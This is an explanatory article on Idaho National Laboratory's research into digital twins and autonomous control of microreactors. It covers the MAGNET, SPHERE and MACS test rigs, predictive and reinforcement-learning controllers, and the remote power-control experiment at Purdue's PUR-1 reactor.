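# Idaho National Laboratory's research on digital twins and autonomous operation of advanced reactors

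## Why run a reactor with fewer operators, and what would a digital twin do?

Idaho National Laboratory (INL) is the United States' national centre for nuclear energy research. The Department of Energy (DOE) owns it, and a contractor, Battelle Energy Alliance, manages it. Since about 2020, engineers there have built a series of digital twins, which are computer models of specific pieces of equipment, updated with live sensor data. One aim is to let a small reactor run with few operators, or with none on site.

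Most of this work concerns microreactors, which are one kind of advanced reactor. Advanced reactors are designs newer than today's large water-cooled plants, and they often use another coolant and rely more on natural processes, such as convection, for safety. *Digital Twin Framework for the Resilient Remote Monitoring and Operation*, a paper from INL and Oregon State University, describes microreactors as factory-built, easy to transport and simple to control, with an upper limit of 20 megawatts of heat. *Digital Twin Verification for Advanced Reactor Remote Operations* (Ulrich, Oncken and colleagues, 2023) gives a range of 2 to 50 megawatts, which would exclude INL's own MARVEL microreactor, at 85 kilowatts of heat. The staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial and university reactors, did not propose a formal definition in a 2025 paper on licensing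 microreactors.

Developers hope to sell microreactors to customers far from a strong power grid, such as arctic communities, mines and military bases. Many of these now burn diesel, which is expensive and awkward to deliver. Oil and gas producers are interested too. Shepherd Power said at a 2025 NRC meeting that it intended to buy reactors from their makers, then own and run them for such customers.

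### The cost of a staffed post

Al Rashdan, Farber and colleagues (2022) write in *Integration of Control Methods and Digital Twins for Advanced Nuclear Reactors*, an INL report, that labour is a primary cost of the existing US reactor fleet. Apte (2026) explains in *Working to automate nuclear plant operations* that large plants can justify a large staff because they run at full capacity and sell enough power, but a scattered fleet of microreactors could not.

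Suppose one control-room post must be staffed for all 8,760 hours of the year. If each worker puts in 1,800 hours a year and costs $150,000, the post takes about five workers and costs $750,000 a year. A 1-megawatt reactor running at full output produces 8,760 megawatt-hours of electricity a year, so the post adds about $86 to the cost of each megawatt-hour. At a 1,000-megawatt plant, it adds less than 9 cents.

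The salary is invented, and a large plant has many more posts than one. But the thousandfold gap comes from the difference in the reactors' size, so it would be the same at any salary. A microreactor that follows a village's demand would have a staffing cost above $86, because it would spend much of the year below full output.

Moving the operators is one way to lower this cost. *Modeling for a Digital Twin-Based Remote Operation System Framework*, an INL conference paper, notes that an owner could put the operating centre where construction is cheap and workers are available. If software also took over some tasks, each centre could look after more reactors. Ulrich and colleagues compare a centre that oversees 100 reactors with one that oversees five, and judge the larger group far more cost-effective. In the calculation above, sharing the post among five reactors cuts its cost to about $17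 a megawatt-hour, and sharing it among 100 cuts it to under $1. The lower figure assumes that one person can safely watch 100 reactors, which no operating record supports.

### What there is to control

A reactor makes heat by fission. A neutron splits a heavy nucleus, usually uranium-235, and the split releases more neutrons, some of which split further nuclei. Engineers track this chain reaction with a number called k-effective, or k. *Enabling a Physical Twin for Control Methods Evaluation* (Farber, Oncken and colleagues, 2024) defines k as the average number of neutrons from one fission that cause another. When k equals one, the neutron population holds steady and the reactor is critical. The population grows when k is above one and shrinks when it is below one.

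Criticality, the point at which a core can sustain a chain reaction, is the normal condition of a running reactor. A critical reactor can still produce almost no power. Patel (2026) reported in *Aalo Atomics’ Test Reactor Reaches Criticality at INL* that Aalo Atomics, a reactor developer, brought a test reactor to criticality at INL by July 4, 2026, under DOE's own safety approval. This showed that the core could sustain a chain reaction, but producing useful power is a separate step.

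Reactivity measures how far a reactor is from criticality. Farber and colleagues calculate it in units called dollars:

reactivity = (k − 1) / (k × β)

Here β is the small fraction of neutrons that emerge late, typically seconds after the fission that led to them. For uranium-235 it is about 0.0065, so a k of 1.001 corresponds to roughly 15 cents. The late neutrons make a reactor manageable because they slow its response enough for motors and people to keep up. At one dollar the chain reaction can grow without them, and power can then rise much too fast for an operator to respond.

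Operators change reactivity by moving material that absorbs neutrons. A control rod lowers reactivity when it slides into the core and raises it when it slides out. A control drum rotates beside the core. Part of its surface carries an absorber, and turning that part towards the core has the same effect as pushing in a rod. MARVEL's design has four drums that use boron carbide as the absorber, plus a central rod for shutting the reactor down.

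Two separate sets of equipment can make such movements. The control system adjusts power in normal running. The protection system shuts the reactor down when a measurement crosses a safety limit, whatever the control system is doing. Ulrich and colleagues note that the protection system needs no command from anyone, and that today's large plants already work this way. This separation is a large part of the case for experimenting with new control software. In a 2026 test, INL software adjusted the power of a university reactor. NucNet quoted Chris Ritter, who directs scientific computing and AI at INL, as saying of the test that "the reactor's own safety controls always have the final say". A bad command from the software should therefore lead to a shutdown rather than an accident, provided that the protection system is independent of the control system and its limits suit the reactor.

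### Four jobs for a digital twin

Engineers do not agree on what a digital twin is, and Ulrich and colleagues call the term a buzzword. For nuclear purposes, the most useful definition comes from the NRC's *Digital Twins*, a web page that sums up research INL led for the regulator. It describes a virtual model of a piece of equipment or a process, synchronized with the original often and accurately enough to "maintain state concurrence", which means that the model keeps matching the original's present condition. An ordinary simulation does not qualify because it starts from assumed conditions and then runs independently of the equipment. The NRC also requires that a nuclear twin exist in digital form, serve some purpose in the life of a plant, and provide insight that was not available or practical before.

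The definition doesn't specify what the twin's output is for. The NRC lists diagnostics, visualizations, recommendations and control signals, which require very different amounts of trust. Press accounts of twins often don't distinguish between them.

Displaying data is the least demanding use of a digital twin. In 2023 INL and Idaho State University completed a twin of the university's AGN-201, a teaching reactor that produces 5 watts of heat. POWER's *Idaho Digital Twin Project Trailblazing for Nuclear* describes a desktop program and a mixed-reality headset that show the reactor's data to its operators. The twin also used machine-learning models to forecast the reactor's performance and flag unusual readings, but it had no part in moving the control rods. INL called it "near real-time" because data crossed the internet in batches. *Digital engineering implementation in nuclear demonstration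 and nonproliferation projects* (Finan, Ritter and colleagues, 2024) gives the interval as five seconds. That is fast enough for a screen, but whether it is fast enough for a controller depends on how quickly the equipment responds.

A twin can also provide advice. Al Rashdan and colleagues cite a model that predicts how much moisture a boiling-water reactor's steam will carry. Planners can choose whether to use the prediction to adjust how they run the plant over the coming fuel cycle.

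When a twin acts on its own predictions, no person checks them first. Nuclear Engineering International reported on an INL experiment with a heat pipe, a sealed tube that moves heat by boiling and condensing a fluid. The twin predicted that temperatures were heading for an undesirable level and adjusted the pipe's temperature without waiting for a person. The test rig, MAGNET, contained no nuclear fuel. In *Regulatory Considerations of Digital Twins for Nuclear Applications*, Andrus, Chwasz and colleagues (2023) found that current and near-term nuclear projects using twins were mostly aimed at systems with no safety function. A project's use of a twin is therefore weak evidence that anyone has let software run a reactor.

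### Remote is not the same as autonomous

Operation is remote when the place of command "is far removed from the feature that is controlled", a definition Ulrich and colleagues take from the NRC. It is autonomous when software chooses the actions. A person in Idaho who sends each command to a reactor in Alaska operates it remotely but not autonomously, while software that turns a reactor's control drums as the crew watches from the next room is autonomous but not remote. Remote monitoring, in which a distant centre receives data but cannot send commands, requires neither remote nor autonomous operation.

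A reactor operated from a distance needs some autonomy. A remote centre will probably have to use communication networks that the reactor's owner does not control, so messages may arrive late, damaged or not at all. Ulrich and colleagues conclude that a distant operator should not make fine adjustments, which depend on quick feedback. Instead, the operator would send a command for the whole system, such as a new power level, and equipment at the reactor would work out the individual movements needed to carry it out. They compare this with fly-by-wire aircraft, in which the pilot's stick sends a request to a computer, which moves the control surfaces.

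Even the most autonomous reactor designs need people. INL researchers call a microreactor that runs with nobody on site a "fission battery." Ulrich and colleagues class it as semi-autonomous because people must still monitor it remotely and take it out of service. They also expect operators to oversee the first advanced reactors constantly, including any that could technically run alone.

Some experiments combine remote and automatic control. In 2026, engineers used both to adjust the power of Purdue University's PUR-1 research reactor. Patel (2026) reported this as a first for the United States in *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control*.

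### INL's framework for autonomous control

Al Rashdan and colleagues propose a framework for the control system. Its central rule is that artificial intelligence never moves the plant's equipment directly. In an imaginary example, a village's power demand rises on a cold evening, and its reactor has to go from 600 to 800 kilowatts.

The framework starts with sensors, which measure quantities such as temperature, pressure and neutron level. In a compact reactor, they must survive heat and radiation for years with little maintenance, so the framework assumes that some will fail.

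Even good sensors do not measure the full state of the plant, meaning everything needed to predict what it will do next. Al Rashdan and colleagues use the example of a robot arm. Its sensors may measure the position of every joint, but position alone does not show whether the arm is moving, which affects what it does next. Methods such as the Kalman filter estimate the full state by combining a model's prediction with measurements collected over time.

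The digital twin supplies the model in two versions. A detailed version runs slowly and tracks the condition of the equipment, where a delay does little harm. A simplified version runs fast enough to estimate the plant's state for immediate decisions. If a thermometer drifts, the twin can replace its reading with a calculated value, known as a virtual sensor. But the twin needs the same readings it checks to stay accurate, so an error in the model could lead it to discard a good measurement and send a wrong value to the controllers.

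A risk model then estimates the danger of each possible action. When operators at today's plants are unsure of the plant's condition, they tend to shut equipment down and investigate. With nobody on site, a shutdown could last a long time and leave the village without power. The framework's stated aim is to avoid unnecessary loss of generation. That is a reasonable goal for an isolated customer, but it means relying on a calculation instead of operators' habitual caution, and Al Rashdan and colleagues acknowledge that reliable failure data for advanced reactors do not yet exist.

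The supervisory controller chooses a power target based on the village's demand, the reactor's estimated state and the risk. It might raise power to 800 kilowatts over twenty minutes, or stop at 700 because one drum motor is wearing out. Al Rashdan and colleagues expect this layer to use machine learning, often reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and uses a score to learn which ones work. The program could be trained on the digital twin before controlling the reactor.

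Low-level controllers then carry out the target. Some follow simple logic, like a household thermostat that switches on below one temperature and off above another. Others make continuous corrections. The most common type in power plants is the PID controller, which computes its output u from the error e, the difference between the desired and measured values:

u = P × e + I × (sum of e over time) + D × (rate of change of e)

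Engineers tune the controller's constants P, I and D so that the reactor reaches 800 kilowatts quickly without overshooting. Operators now retune such controllers as a plant ages, which is one of the tasks that a microreactor's owner could not afford to staff.

Al Rashdan and colleagues keep machine learning out of this bottom layer because it can be slow to compute, its inner workings are hard to explain, and nobody can guarantee its stability. Conventional controllers limit what the supervisory layer can make the plant do, though they offer less protection against a permissible but unwise target. For example, a PID controller would deliver 800 kilowatts if the supervisory layer set that target, even if 700 was the sensible choice.

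A person can override the system or set the target in place of the software. Al Rashdan and colleagues expect this role to be significant early in a reactor's life and to shrink as the reactor accumulates operating history. They do not say how much history that would take.

The framework is a research design, and some of its parts were still marked as missing in 2022. These included the risk model and the links between the supervisory layer and the controllers below it, the parts that would make the system autonomous. INL has kept the framework since then. Farber and colleagues reprinted the diagram in 2024, and *Creating a Simulation Platform for Research and Development of Advanced Control Algorithms* (2025) presents it again as a hierarchical control framework. *A digital twin framework for generation-IV reactors* pairs a digital twin with a reinforcement-learning supervisor for a reactor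 cooled by molten fluoride salt. INL has tested automatic control cautiously, starting with electrically heated rigs such as MAGNET, then moving to a mock-up with real drum motors and lights in place of fuel, and then to a control rod in a working reactor.

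## How does a twin control equipment, and what has INL tested without nuclear fuel?

On 30 March 2022, INL engineers connected a digital twin to the controls of the Microreactor Agile Non-Nuclear Experimental Testbed (MAGNET). Electric heaters in a metal block heated a single heat pipe, which contained sodium and a wick that drew the condensed sodium back to the hot end. Some microreactor designs use many such pipes instead of pumped coolant.

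### From a thermometer to a heater

In the test described in *MAGNET Digital Twin Demo Report* (Browning and Wilsdon, 2022), ten thermocouples (electrical thermometers) sent readings from inside the pipe to LabVIEW, the software that ran the rig. A laptop on the rig's network ran a machine-learning model that forecast each temperature ten minutes ahead and updated the forecasts every minute. If a forecast crossed a limit, the twin wrote a file containing only a new target temperature. LabVIEW discarded any file that held something other than a number from 0 to 600°C. An operator then approved the change, and LabVIEW applied it.

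Published accounts of the test disagree on whether a person had to approve the twin's corrections. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the twin acted without waiting for a person, and the Office of Nuclear Energy's *Idaho National Laboratory Demonstrates First Digital Twin of a Simulated Microreactor* (2022) calls the control autonomous. According to the test report, software chose each correction but a person had to allow it, so the test was semi-autonomous at most.

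INL's DeepLynx platform, an open-source data warehouse, stores sensor readings and passes them to other programs. Engineers wanted a cloud copy of DeepLynx to feed the twin directly, but the rig's network had no secure link to the cloud, so staff transferred data by hand from time to time during the test. People wearing mixed-reality headsets could then see the temperatures overlaid on the real pipe, but the readings were only as recent as the last transfer.

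A simplified example with invented numbers shows how a forecast leads to a correction. Suppose the pipe is cooling by 4°C a minute, the lower limit is 450°C, and the twin assumes that the cooling will continue at the same rate. At 500°C, the ten-minute forecast is 460°C, so the twin does nothing. Three minutes later, the pipe is at 488°C and the forecast is 448°C, which is below the limit, so the twin proposes a target of 500°C. The operator has about nine and a half minutes to approve it before the pipe reaches the limit.

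The real cooling run was similar. Operators set the target to 450°C. When the heater temperature reached 483°C, the twin forecast that one thermocouple's reading would drop below 450°C within ten minutes, and it moved the target back to 500°C.

The heating run went less well. The pipe was supposed to heat from 500 to 550°C over half an hour, at 100°C an hour. But the control screen built for the twin had no setting for the heating rate, and the pipe reached 550°C in about 2 minutes 20 seconds. The twin had time for only two or three forecasts and missed the crossing. It did not lower the target until about five minutes after the run began. A ten-minute forecast gives little warning if the model needs several minutes to detect a new trend.

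Browning and Wilsdon call the forecasts generally very accurate, but they had not yet calculated an overall error. Three times, the first forecast after a temperature change was physically impossible. They suggest adding logic to catch such values before the twin acts on them.

The test used real heaters, sensors and corrections, but the heat pipe never got hot enough to work. Its sodium starts to carry heat at about 620°C, and LabVIEW capped the temperature at 600°C. The engineers also left out their physics model of the pipe because they lacked the data to make it accurate enough. The test therefore showed that a learned forecast could be used to correct the temperature of a heated block, but it provided little evidence of how well a twin can manage a working heat pipe.

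### SPHERE and remote monitoring

A remote operator needs fresher data than the copies carried by hand from MAGNET. INL tried a live connection on a smaller rig called SPHERE, the Single Primary Heat Extraction and Removal Emulator, which has one sodium heat pipe and six electric heaters. *Development and Demonstration Testbed for the Remote Operations and Monitoring of Microreactors* (Oncken, Stevens and colleagues, 2024) describes the first experiment. Once a second, the rig's computer sent readings to another computer, where DeepLynx stored them and an operator's display collected the latest values.

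The two computers shared a local wired network, and the second sent no commands back, so this was remote monitoring over a short distance. Oncken and colleagues planned to add commands later, with one twin at the rig and another in the control room. Both twins would simulate each command, and the rig would carry it out only if their predictions matched and stayed within safe limits.

The experiment also produced examples of faults for such a system to recognize. The engineers cut the power of two neighbouring heaters by 30%, expecting a clear cold spot. Compared with normal running, readings from the two nearest thermocouples fell by only 2.7 and 2.2°C relative to a reference thermocouple on the other side. Thermocouples of this type can be wrong by 4.5°C at 600°C, so an operator could not tell whether the block had cooled or the readings were inaccurate. A 70% cut produced falls of 6.0 and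 4.9°C, just large enough to distinguish from sensor error.

These results show that a partial failure is hard to detect from temperature alone, even with 43 thermocouples on a small rig, because metal spreads heat and hides the fault. The four sensors also split two against two, so a majority vote would not have settled which pair was right. Oncken and colleagues suggest comparing larger groups of sensors from other parts of the rig.

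### Real drum motors and a core made of lights

INL built the Microreactor Automated Control System (MACS) to test the control of drums, which MAGNET and SPHERE lack. MACS has four motor-driven control drums like those in MARVEL's design. The drums surround ViBRANT, a mock core that uses light in place of neutrons. ViBRANT has 18 strips of 35 LEDs, and each strip represents one of the outer fuel rods in MARVEL's 36-rod core.

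Farber and colleagues used a program called COMMAND to connect this hardware to computer models of MARVEL. COMMAND reads the angles of the real drums, calculates k from them, and then calculates the reactivity from k. It passes the reactivity to RELAP5-3D, which simulates the reactor's power and coolant. COMMAND then divides the total power among the fuel rods and sets the brightness of each LED strip to match.

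The hard step is calculating k from the drum angles. MCNP, the program normally used for this, simulates the paths of neutrons through a detailed model of the core. It took about five minutes on 960 processor cores for each arrangement of the drums, but the drums could move every few seconds. Farber and colleagues therefore ran MCNP in advance and used the results to train a surrogate model, a fast approximation of the slower program. They chose six angles for each drum, which gives 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 1,296 arrangements, and symmetry reduced the number of runs to 666. They trained one neural network to predict k and another to predict how power is spread through the core, and both produce results in milliseconds.

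The six angles were 36 degrees apart, so the surrogates had to make estimates for almost every position used in the tests, including adjustments of a single degree. Farber and colleagues chose the size of the networks by testing them on values interpolated between MCNP runs. New MCNP runs at intermediate angles would have been a stronger check.

In the power-range test, a person moved one drum by command to take the simulated reactor from 85 kilowatts to about 14 and then back towards full power. One drum was enough because small rotations have large effects, and moving all four by hand would have been difficult. After each turn to lower the power, the power fell quickly and then more slowly, because the fuel added reactivity as it cooled. This temperature feedback helps to steady a real reactor. LEDs and electric heaters have no nuclear feedback, so MACS gets it from RELAP5-3D, and any error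 in that program's physics would carry over to the test.

The power-tilt test set the drums at different angles on opposite sides of the core, two at about 105 degrees and two at 180. The simulated reactor settled at 81 kilowatts. The brightest strip was at 96.5% of full intensity and the dimmest at 85.0%, a difference observers could hardly see. The engineers repeated the test, changing only the display scale so that 80% power turned the lights off and 100% left them fully lit. The strips then ranged from 24% to 81%, and the tilt was obvious. Farber and colleagues say they did not intend the second test to support scientific conclusions.

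*Microreactor Automated Control System* (Ramuhalli, McConnell and colleagues, 2025) describes the next step, in which Oak Ridge National Laboratory and INL used a PID controller to turn the real drums and adjust the power of a simulated core based on MARVEL. The controller followed the requested power reasonably well when it rose and fell every 30 seconds, but poorly when the cycle was 10 seconds. Part of the lag came from the motors and the communication link, and a purely simulated test can easily miss such delays.

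According to Nuclear News' *INL researchers use LEDs to shed light on next-gen reactors* (2026), MACS has the same actuator technology that MARVEL will have and can simulate a day of the reactor's operation in ten minutes. This is useful for rehearsing a daily schedule, but engineers need to run MACS at normal speed to measure the effect of motor delays.

### Model predictive control

A PID controller responds to errors that have already appeared. The MAGNET twin looked ahead, but its response was fixed in advance: if a forecast crossed the limit, it reset the target to 500°C. Model predictive control compares many possible responses before choosing one. To raise a reactor's power, such a controller would repeat four steps, often more than once a second:

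1. Estimate the reactor's present state from the latest measurements.
2. Use a fast model to predict the effect of different sequences of drum movements over a short period, such as the next half-minute.
3. Choose the sequence with the lowest cost that keeps temperatures and other quantities within their limits.
4. Carry out only the first movement, take new measurements and start again.

The cost is a score that engineers design. Lin, Oncken and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Data-Driven Model Predictive Control for Heat Pipe Microreactors*, control a rod instead of drums and use a cost of this form:

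cost = sum over the predicted steps of [(predicted power − target power)² + ε × (change in rod position)²]

The first term penalizes missing the target. The second penalizes large movements, and the constant ε sets the weight of that penalty. The controller plans again after every measurement, so it can correct small errors in its predictions.

Ramuhalli and colleagues connected a predictive controller of this kind to the MACS software, but bypassed the real drums and assumed that each drum reached its target angle instantly. The simulated power followed a 100-second cycle between 70 and 100 kilowatts. They judged that the predictive controller lagged less than the PID controller had, but the comparison was biased in its favour because the PID controller had been tested with real motors and faster cycles. The predictive controller also needed more computing time and could not keep up with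 the 0.3-second control cycle used for the PID controller, so the engineers used 0.5 seconds. Its reactivity requests were also jagged, possibly because its internal model differed from the simulated reactor. As of August 2025, tests with the real drums were still to come.

A predictive controller needs an accurate model, but a model can become inaccurate as reactor parts wear out or fail. INL has tried two remedies, both in simulation. In the first, Lin and colleagues retrained part of a neural network whenever its predictions drifted too far from the measurements. Their simulated core had one heat pipe and a normal power of 4,000 watts. Without retraining, the root-mean-square difference between the core's power and its target was 650 watts. Retraining cut this error to 215 watts, and tuning the retraining method cut it to 179. With a model that matched the simulated reactor exactly, the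 error was still 168 watts, so retraining removed nearly all of the error caused by a poor model. Lin and colleagues had not validated the simulated reactor against a real one.

The second remedy is for a broken heat pipe. *Adaptive Model Predictive Control for Heat Pipe–Cooled Microreactors*, a 2024 journal article, starts from the idea that a reactor might still be controllable after losing one pipe. The study simulated a planned test rig, a steel block with 37 heat pipes and 54 electric heater rods that imitates how heat moves through a reactor core. INL had not built the rig, which would have had no nuclear feedback.

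In *Anticipatory Control for Microreactor* (Lin, Oncken and Agarwal, 2025), the controller compares measured temperatures with its predictions. If the gap is too large and the pattern matches a known failure, it switches to a model trained for that failure. The standard model is enough when every pipe works. When one pipe failed, the adaptive controller predicted that temperatures would exceed their upper limit and changed its commands to prevent this. It then followed the planned power output and kept steady temperatures within their limits.

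The switch depends on having a suitable model ready. Engineers can simulate the loss of each pipe in advance, but 37 pipes have 37 possible single failures and 666 possible pairs of failures. Lin and colleagues left multiple failures for later work. Based on the SPHERE results, a partial failure may also change the temperatures too little for the controller to detect.

### Reinforcement learning

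Predictive control searches for a control action every time it acts. Reinforcement learning does most of that searching beforehand, usually in a simulation, guided by a score called a reward. It produces a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. After training, using the policy takes very little computing time.

Engineers at the University of Michigan and INL applied this method to control drums. Radaideh, Tunkle and colleagues (2024), in *Multistep Criticality Search and Power Shaping in Microreactors with Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a 4-megawatt reactor based on Westinghouse's eVinci design. It has 12 drums, which the study moved in six pairs. The program had to choose angles that made the core critical and spread power evenly among its six sectors. It did this for fresh fuel, and again for fuel after two and four years of use. In simplified form, the reward was:

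reward = 1 / (distance of k from one + unevenness of power)

Training a policy took 1.2 million steps, far too many to run a detailed neutron calculation at each one. As with MACS, the engineers used surrogate models instead, which they trained on 750 runs of a neutron program called Serpent. With these models, training a policy took about an hour, and the policy could then choose a set of angles in about 0.025 seconds.

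Radaideh and colleagues compared two learning algorithms. The better one, proximal policy optimization, limits how much the policy can change in each update. It brought k to within 0.0001 of one at all three fuel ages. The most powerful sector produced at most 0.3% more power than average, inside the study's 2% limit. The other algorithm, advantage actor-critic, did well with fresh and four-year-old fuel but failed at two years, where k was 0.995. With the uranium-235 value of β, that is about 77 cents below critical, so the chain reaction would die away.

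The reported margin overstates the precision of the better result, because the engineers appear to have scored the chosen angles with the surrogates, whose average error in k was about 0.0008. That error is eight times the reported margin and equals roughly 12 cents of reactivity. Running Serpent at the chosen angles would show how close the core was to critical.

The task was also much simpler than running a reactor. The program set the drums three times, with no limit on their speed and no changes in power or temperature to manage. Its choices did not affect how the fuel aged, because that was calculated once, with every drum fixed at 90 degrees. Radaideh and colleagues point out that the program found what nuclear engineers already know, that turning the drums evenly balances the power. Because the answer was already known, the task was a good first check of the method, but it does not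 show that the method can handle problems engineers have not solved.

The study also gives machine learning a more direct role than INL's framework for autonomous control would allow, because the policy picks the drum angles itself. Radaideh and colleagues expect any real-time use to need intense scrutiny because it is hard to inspect how the policy chooses angles. They propose testing it next on simulated changes in power demand, with realistic limits on how fast the drums can turn.

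## What has been done on working reactors, and what can MARVEL and DOME add?

MAGNET, SPHERE and MACS contain no nuclear fuel, so researchers cannot use them to test how software handles a real chain reaction. The 2023 twin of AGN-201, Idaho State University's 5-watt teaching reactor, did use data from a real chain reaction, but it could only forecast the reactor's behavior. *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026) uses a classification in which such a system is a digital shadow, because data flow only from the reactor to the model, while in a full twin information also flows back. A bad forecast from a shadow can mislead an operator, but if the model can also send commands to the reactor, a bad forecast can move a control rod as well.

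### The three-site experiment at PUR-1

On 13 July 2026, INL announced that software operating from Idaho had adjusted the power of a working reactor in Indiana. The reactor, PUR-1, belongs to Purdue University, which ran the experiment with INL and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. Its core of 16 fuel assemblies sits in a pool of water about five metres deep. Operators regulate the reactor with three control rods. Curtiss-Wright's *Digital Control System Purdue University* gives its licensed power as 10 kilowatts. Purdue University's *At the nation's only all-digital nuclear reactor, engineers conduct the first experiments* (2026) compares its output to the power used by ten microwave ovens. Purdue replaced the reactor's analogue controls with digital ones in 2019, and PUR-1 is the only all-digital reactor that the NRC has licensed.

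Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) describes a loop that connected INL's high-performance computers, the PUR-1 reactor, and a Microsoft Azure cloud environment in Virginia. The software calculated movements for an auxiliary control rod, and the DeepLynx data platform delivered them. At first, an ordinary digital control loop made the adjustments. The engineers then added a reinforcement-learning model, which ran inside software that simulates the reactor's physics. PUR-1's own safety systems kept full control throughout.

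The task was to smooth out small fluctuations and hold the power steady, which is much narrower than starting a reactor, matching its output to a village's demand or responding to a broken part. INL says that nobody at Purdue moved a control rod by hand during the adjustments, but people may still have been present.

Neither INL nor Nuclear News' *Researchers demonstrate remote real-time adjustment of PUR-1 reactor* (2026) reports the reactor's power during the test, the strength of the rod, the length of the run, the delay in the commands or the size of the corrections. They also do not report how far the power would have drifted without the software, or whether the learned model did better than the ordinary loop. The experiment therefore shows that software could move a rod in a live reactor through the connection, but not yet how well it controlled the power.

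The role of the reinforcement-learning model is also unclear. INL's framework for autonomous control would let such a model set a power target while a conventional controller moves the rods. The announcement says only that the model made the loop "further autonomous", which could mean that it set power targets or determined the rod movements itself.

INL paid for the work through Laboratory Directed Research and Development, which funds research that national laboratories choose themselves. INL presents the result as a contribution to the Genesis Mission, the Department of Energy's national AI effort. The nuclear part of the mission aims to speed up the design, licensing, construction and operation of reactors while keeping people in the loop. A controller that acts without a person approving each step goes further than that description.

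### What the software could move

Theos and colleagues describe equipment at PUR-1 that was almost certainly part of the three-site experiment, though they do not report the experiment itself. The equipment, a test bed called CERVEROS, sits in the reactor pool and has its own controller. A motor moves a rod of indium foils sealed in plastic. As the rod moves, it displaces some of the water that slows neutrons, which slightly changes the reactivity.

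The reactor and the test bed have separate connections to the twin. Readings from PUR-1 leave through a data diode, which lets data travel in only one direction. Commands from the twin can reach CERVEROS but not the reactor's control system. If the July experiment used this arrangement, the software in Idaho had no path to PUR-1's three main rods.

To measure the strength of the auxiliary rod, the Purdue engineers moved it in small steps and recorded how fast the neutron count changed. An operator made opposite adjustments to keep the reactor critical. The engineers then converted each rate of change into reactivity with a standard formula, the inhour equation:

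reactivity = l / T + sum over six groups of [βᵢ / (1 + λᵢ × T)]

T is the reactor period, the time it takes power to grow by a factor of about 2.7. The lifetime of a prompt neutron, l, is a tiny fraction of a second. The delayed neutrons fall into six groups, each with its own fraction β and a decay constant λ that determines how late they emerge.

Suppose PUR-1's power is rising by 0.1% a second, so that it would take more than 11 minutes to double. T is then about 1,000 seconds, and the first term is negligible. Theos and colleagues' values for PUR-1's six groups give a reactivity of 0.00008. Dividing this by the total late fraction, 0.0075, gives about 1 cent.

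Theos and colleagues publish the rod's strength only as a curve, but they describe its effects as small. Beyond about 30 centimetres of travel, each further step changes the neutron count so little that measurement error becomes a large part of the result. A weak rod is a sensible choice for a first experiment because a wrong command can be noticed before it has much effect. But this means the experiment was safe mainly because the software could do little to the reactor. A controller that turned MARVEL's main drums could make far more serious mistakes.

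### Delays and lost messages

PUR-1's twin has to keep up with a reactor control system that updates once a second. For a command that returns to the equipment, the total delay is:

total delay = time to send readings + time to compute + time to send the command

In separate tests at PUR-1, engineers sent up to 2,000 encrypted signals from the reactor to the twin with an average delay of about 390 milliseconds, which left 610 milliseconds for computing and the return trip. If the return trip took as long, 220 milliseconds would remain for computing. The twin's fast models of power and reactivity ran within the 610-millisecond limit. Its three-dimensional map of neutrons sometimes exceeded the limit because drawing it on a screen took too long, but the software could still have used the underlying data in time.

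These figures do not show the delay between Idaho, Virginia and Indiana, but delay matters less when a reactor's power changes slowly. If power is rising by 0.1% a second, one extra second of delay lets it rise by another 0.1%. Delay matters more when the target changes quickly, as in the 10-second cycle that the MACS controller followed poorly.

Messages can also be lost. Purdue's twin uses a Kalman filter to estimate the reactor's state. When readings stop, the filter continues with its model's predictions alone, and a PID controller can use the estimate in place of the missing measurement. A short gap should do little harm because the estimate starts from the last good reading, but errors in the model can build up during a longer one.

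Those errors can be substantial. Theos and colleagues compared the twin's predictions with PUR-1's measured power as operators twice took the reactor from zero to 10%, up to 65% and back to zero. The average difference was 9.2%, which they attribute mainly to inaccurate rod-strength curves and to errors passed from one model to the next. A controller that receives fresh readings can correct for an error of that size, but one that has lost its readings cannot.

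The filter can also flag suspicious readings. It squares the gap between each measurement and its prediction, then divides the result by the variance expected from normal noise. For one signal, a threshold of 3.84 gives a 5% chance of a false alarm at each check. At one check a second, that would be about 180 false alarms an hour, too many for an operator to investigate. Theos and colleagues therefore add a margin and count alarms over time, so that a lasting fault stands out from a brief disturbance.

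### Checking a fast model against a real core

Purdue engineers also measured neutrons in PUR-1, a check that the simulated studies of drums and rods lacked. They placed more than 60 gold foils at the edge of the core. Neutrons made some of the gold radioactive, and its gamma rays showed how many neutrons had reached each foil.

The detailed simulation differed from these measurements by 6.75% on average. But it took about 18 minutes per rod arrangement, even after the engineers cut it from two hours. They used about 2,500 runs to train a fast surrogate model, which differed from the simulation by an average of 3.62% over the whole core. The surrogate's average error against the gold-foil measurements was 17.81%.

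Part of the gap arises because the foils were near the edge of the core, where neutrons are scarcer and the surrogate is less accurate. Even so, the result shows the limits of testing a surrogate only against the program used to train it, as the drum studies with MACS and the eVinci-based model did. Such tests can't detect errors in the program itself, and averaging can hide local errors that matter for a particular sensor or fuel rod.

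### Purdue's other experiments

In September 2026, Patel reported a US first at PUR-1. This was probably the July experiment, since a later test of the same kind could hardly have been the first.

Theos and colleagues instead tested the twin as an aid to operators. In runs between zero and 65% power, the operators requested a prediction from the twin before moving the reactor's rods. The twin's software also includes PID, reinforcement-learning and predictive controllers for the auxiliary rod.

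A third project, with the University of New Mexico, has its own funding from the Department of Energy's Nuclear Energy University Programs. According to Chatzidakis (2026), PUR-1's associate director, it aims for semi-autonomous control of PUR-1 and of VSLIMM, a small reactor design. The software first identifies what the reactor is doing, such as starting up or running at constant power, and checks the sensors for anomalies. Fixed rules then limit the actions it may consider. A machine-learning model forecasts the result of each remaining action, and the software discards any that would break a safety limit, scores the rest and selects the one with the best score.

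That design makes the software's decisions easier to review than those of a policy that maps readings directly to a rod movement, because an engineer can see which actions the software rejected and the effect it predicted for each. The forecasts still have to be right, because the software can only discard a dangerous action if it predicts the danger. Chatzidakis lists load following, in which power tracks demand, among the project's tests, but that alone does not establish that the software moved a rod in the live reactor.

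### What MARVEL can add

PUR-1 hardly warms up, which makes it a poor stand-in for a microreactor in one important respect. In an earlier Purdue experiment that Theos and colleagues used to check their heat model, the water near the top of the pool warmed by only about 0.2°C an hour over five hours. The reactor's heat is therefore unlikely to disturb a short control test.

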